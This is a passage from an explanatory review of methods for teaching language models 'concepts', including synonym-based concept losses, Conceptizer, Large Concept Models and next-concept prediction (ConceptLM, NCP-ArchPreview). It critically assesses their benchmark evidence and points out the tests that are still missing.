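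Applying the concept loss to a single word in each passage worked about as well as applying it to all the nouns, verbs and adjectives, and a quarter of the passages worked about as well as all of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models need only a little of this training. A few thousand words can't cover the concepts of English, so these results also suggest that the training didn't teach individual concepts. It may instead have caused a general change, such as making the last layer depend more on meaning and less on exact wording.

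### Gains on knowledge but not on common sense

The concept-trained models also did slightly better than all the controls on three sets of multiple-choice science questions. On three tests of common sense, which included choosing a sensible way to carry out a household task, they did no better than models trained with the ordinary loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that synonyms can sharpen the meanings of particular words, which helps with factual questions, but don't capture the expectations about situations that common sense depends on.

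The science scores could have improved without the model learning any science. The researchers scored each answer by the probability that the model gave to its words, so the competition between wordings that Holtzman and colleagues described could affect the results. Training could then raise a score just by making a correct but unusual wording more probable.

### Synonyms and broader terms

Iyer and colleagues had tried a related method in January 2026, but only on nouns and with a single base model, Llama-3-8B. They used hypernyms (broader terms, such as "dessert" for "cake") as well as synonyms. Some of these words came from WordNet, and others from an assistant version of the model that was given the whole sentence. The training text was about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and summaries of news articles, all dated after the model's release.

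Their loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities, where the later method adds up the probabilities first:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

For "placed", "put" and "attached" in the earlier example, this gives (1.61 + 1.90 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.94. The loss is lowest when each of the three words has a probability of one third, so it penalises a model for preferring the more natural word, even if people use that word nine times out of ten. In a second version, the researchers made a copy of the sentence for each alternative noun and used the ordinary loss, which has much the same effect at that position.

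The synonym sets were also loose. Iyer and colleagues' set for "cake" includes "pie" and "cookie", so the training would reward a model for treating different kinds of food as interchangeable. In another example, the text reads "This word has appeared in 53". The model with ordinary training predicted five forms of "articles", while the concept-trained models also predicted "searches", "episodes" and "cases". The researchers see this as broader conceptual understanding, but the longer list may only show that the models had become less certain, since a word that has appeared in 53 articles hasn't necessarily appeared in 53 episodes.

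The team then trained each model on seven tasks, including detecting spam and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Iyer and colleagues report that the concept-trained models were consistently better than the controls, but the scores are much less regular. With one version of the concept loss, the model trained on scientific abstracts scored 82% on judging whether sentences follow, while the model trained on news scored 35%. Guessing would give about 33%. One of the ordinary controls reached 87%, more than nearly all the concept-trained models. There were also 32 concept-trained models and only eight further-trained controls, and the best of 32 will tend to beat the best of eight even if the method makes no difference. Two of the concept variants have identical scores on six of the seven tasks, which suggests an error in the table.

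The later experiments by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence because they cover nine models and repeat each run three times. One of their controls uses extra sentences with synonyms, which was the most successful version in the earlier study. The concept loss did better than this control on similarity.

### A fixed vocabulary of concepts

In both studies, each set applies to only one sentence, so the alternatives to "safety" in one passage aren't linked to those in another. *Conceptizer*, from October 2026, replaces these sets with a fixed vocabulary of 9,061 concepts that every model can share. Two language models and WordNet proposed replacements for words in real sentences, and a third language model kept the ones that fitted. For "safety" after "practice the following sun", it kept "protection", "prevention" and "care" from 43 candidates. *Conceptizer* then merged overlapping sets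 from different words. Concept 1450, for instance, contains "safety", "protection" and "security".

A word can belong to several concepts, and the method divides its probability equally among them. In the example, the model gives "safety" and "protection" about 32% each. "Safety" belongs to nine concepts and "protection" to 22, so they contribute about 3.6% + 1.5% = 5.1% to concept 1450. Other words bring the total to 5.2%. The loss pushes this total toward the training target for the passage, which is 68.7%. After 50,000 steps with this loss, a small Llama model gave 26% to "safety", the word actually in the text, and 42% to its synonym "protection", compared with 34% and 39% after ordinary training.

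The nine models in this study had already been through post-training, but the results followed the same pattern as for the base models. Scores on science questions were 0.5 to 1.9 points higher than with ordinary training, and scores on common sense did not clearly change. The models also did 0.5 to 1.0 points better at classifying sentiment, emotion and abusive language.

These gains are hard to credit to concepts, because *Conceptizer* also reports models trained with the ordinary loss and extra weight on the selected words, without synonyms. These models gave synonyms less probability than the concept-trained models but did about equally well on the science, sentiment and commonsense tests. Grouping words may therefore not be needed for better test scores. It does seem to matter for human-like similarity, since extra weight was not enough in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

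### Sentences and phrases

In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) at Meta had a model predict the next sentence instead of the next token. A separate encoder network turns each sentence into an embedding. The model predicts the next sentence's embedding from the earlier ones, and a decoder turns the prediction into words. Meta's summary of the paper describes a concept as a higher-level idea or action that doesn't depend on any one language or on whether it is in text or speech. The model could perform a task in many languages without being trained on that task in them, and did this better than token-based models of the same size.

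That result is an advantage of working with meanings, but much of it comes from the encoder, which gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning before the Large Concept Model begins to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't show that predicting sentences creates concepts. A sentence is also a different kind of thing from a concept. "The dog chased a cat" combines at least three concepts, and someone who has them can also understand "The cat chased a dog".

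Replacing tokens altogether also requires a special decoder. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) instead describes a model that predicts its own later internal states during training but still writes text one token at a time.

*Improving Large Language Models with Concept-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses concepts that are split across several tokens. Llama 3 splits "ribonucleic acid" into "rib", "on", "ucle", "ic" and "acid", and ordinary training predicts these pieces one at a time. The researchers instead trained a Llama 3 assistant to predict the next five tokens at every position. They used four extra output layers for the additional predictions, which they removed after training. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the model solved 49.3% of the problems, compared with 40.5% after ordinary training on the same examples.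 On a mathematics test the gain was smaller, from 23.7% to 25.2%.

A model's later layers can put the pieces of a word back together, which weakens the argument about broken words. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, formed its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge without being trained on whole phrases as units.

Chen, Huang and colleagues checked whether concepts explained the improvement. In programs, they counted expressions of several tokens, such as the contents of brackets or quotation marks, as concepts. The gain was 11.7 points on problems with more of these expressions than average, and 7.6 points on the rest. They consider this consistent with better conceptual understanding but not conclusive. A model that had only become better at finishing long strings would show the same pattern.

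### Predicting a code for the next four tokens

The largest experiments use a method called next-concept prediction, which Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. Their model, ConceptLM, learns its concepts during pre-training and still writes ordinary tokens. It works in five steps, shown here as if the internal state for each token were a single number:

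1. **Encode.** The first layers turn four tokens into internal states, say 2, 4, 3 and 7.
2. **Pool.** The model averages them, which gives 4.
3. **Quantise.** The model compares the average with a learned list of reference values, called a codebook. If the entries are 1, 5 and 9, the nearest is 5, and training moves that entry slightly toward 4. Over time the codebook comes to cover the averages that occur most.
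4. **Predict.** Another set of layers, the concept module, has access only to the earlier groups. It gives the three entries weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so its prediction is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.6. The loss for this step is the squared error, (4.6 − 4)² = 0.36.
5. **Feed back.** The model adds the prediction to the states of the individual tokens, and the remaining layers use the result to predict the next token. A shift in position prevents information from later tokens from leaking into the prediction.

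Training combines three losses, where α and β are weights that the developers choose:

total loss = next-token loss + α × concept-prediction loss + β × codebook loss

In the larger successor, NCP-ArchPreview, each state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The model cuts the list into 32 segments, each with its own codebook of 128 entries. This allows 128³² combinations, or about 3 × 10⁶⁷, far more than the number of four-token runs in any corpus. So the "concept vocabulary" is more like a set of coordinates than a dictionary of ideas. The four-token groups also don't follow the boundaries of words and phrases. "Ribonucleic acid" has five tokens, so it can't fit into one group.

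Liu, Song and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights from scratch. The largest averaged 45.1% on nine tests, compared with 43.9% for an ordinary GPT-2 of similar design and 43.5% for a GPT-2 with extra layers to match its size. ContextLM, an earlier model that also processes tokens in groups but has no explicit concept target, averaged 45.0%. At this size, nearly all of the improvement came with the grouped architecture, and the concept target added about 0.1 points.

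They measured the effect of the target more directly by training a smaller model of the same design with different losses. It averaged 39.4% on the nine tests with the next-token loss alone and 40.3% with all three losses. (The paper gives the first average as 39.6%, but the nine scores it lists average 39.4%.) Adding only the concept-prediction loss or only the codebook loss made almost no difference. More than a quarter of the gain came from one test with two possible answers, on which the models scored 50.7% and 53.0%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

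The team also added the method to Llama-3.1-8B, an existing base model, and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. The modified model averaged 47.6% on four tests, compared with 47.5% for the original design after the same training. A few extra layers may be hard to fit into a model that is already trained, so a fair trial of the method needs pre-training from the start.

### Next-concept prediction at scale

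The Intern-NCP Team ran that trial. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a model with 8.9 billion weights that learned by both next-token and next-concept prediction over 5.73 trillion tokens. The team built it on the design of OLMo-3-7B, an open base model, and used the same training data. NCP-ArchPreview reached OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens. At the end of this stage its loss was 0.091 lower, so it gave the actual next token about 10% more probability on a typical prediction.

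Most of this comparison is between models of different sizes. OLMo-3-7B has 32 layers and NCP-ArchPreview has 40, eight of them in the concept module. Those eight run only once for every four tokens, so they cost about as much computation as two ordinary layers. The team also added new connections between layers, which have nothing to do with concepts and lowered the loss by themselves. Shorter runs help to separate these causes:

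| NCP-ArchPreview design compared with | Length of training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.73 trillion tokens | Loss lower by 0.091 |
| An ordinary model with equal computation | 200 billion tokens | Clearly lower loss |
| An ordinary model of equal size | 200 billion tokens | Slightly higher loss, with 85% of the computation |
| A smaller ordinary model with the new connections and about equal computation | 150 billion tokens | Loss lower by 0.0098 on average |

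The most important comparison for a claim about concepts is with an ordinary model of equal size, because one might expect a model that represents text much better to perform better with the same number of weights. The next-concept model performed almost as well as the ordinary one and used less computation. This is useful to engineers because the design reduces the computation needed to train a larger model, but it is weak support for the idea that next-token prediction holds models back. The comparison also covers only the first 3.5% of the full training run.

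In the last row, the smaller version of NCP-ArchPreview gave the actual next token about 1% more probability than its rival did. This lead was larger than the ordinary model's gain from also predicting the token two places ahead. The objective itself seems to help a little, since when the team built up the full-sized design piece by piece, adding the concept-prediction loss at the end lowered the next-token loss further.

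The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* gives the model an average test score of 49.0% after the main stage of pre-training, compared with 46.6% for OLMo-3-7B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, NCP-ArchPreview scored 45.3% and OLMo-3-7B scored 39.3%. But NCP-ArchPreview has a quarter more weights, so it should do somewhat better anyway, and the report compares it with an ordinary model of equal size only on loss, not on test scores. After NCP-ArchPreview and OLMo-3-7B had each trained on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, the average lead fell from 2.45 points to 0.59, and NCP-ArchPreview was behind on HumanEval, at 45.6% against 49.3%.

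### What these models have not been tested on

A lower loss is an uncertain sign even of general ability. The Intern-NCP Team tried three set-ups for the second stage of training, and the lower a set-up's final loss, the worse it did on the tests. The team suspects that the training text matched the tests poorly.

A lower loss also doesn't guarantee that the new internal target works as intended. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can predict its next internal state perfectly by making all its states the same, but those states are useless for predicting words. A model can also predict every next token as well as possible while its states drift in directions that don't affect the output. The paper therefore recommends measuring the error in predicting both states and tokens, and checking how many independent directions the states use.

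There is some evidence that NCP-ArchPreview uses its codes. When the team froze the rest of the model and trained only the codebooks and the layers that predict codes (17 million weights in total), its average on two mathematics tests rose from 30.6% to 34.8%, and its score on trivia questions rose from 40.3% to 49.5%. But a code can carry useful information about the next few words without standing for a kind, property or rule. To find out what the codes represent, researchers would have to test them for sensitivity and specificity, as Templeton and colleagues did with the bridge feature.

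None of the teams reports testing whether its models can use the concepts they define, whether they rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, or what rule they adopt when they learn a new task. Most of the evaluations measure knowledge, classification, mathematics, programming or prediction. The similarity ratings that Zhang and colleagues used come closest to testing whether concepts are human-like, but they compare whole sentences and don't test what a model infers from a concept. Only Chen, Huang and colleagues tried directly to tie an improvement to concepts, by counting expressions in brackets.

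The missing tests matter because a new objective could improve every score so far without changing how a model generalises. It could even make the problem harder to notice, because a model's predictions can improve without the model learning the underlying law, as happened with the Keplerian model of orbits.
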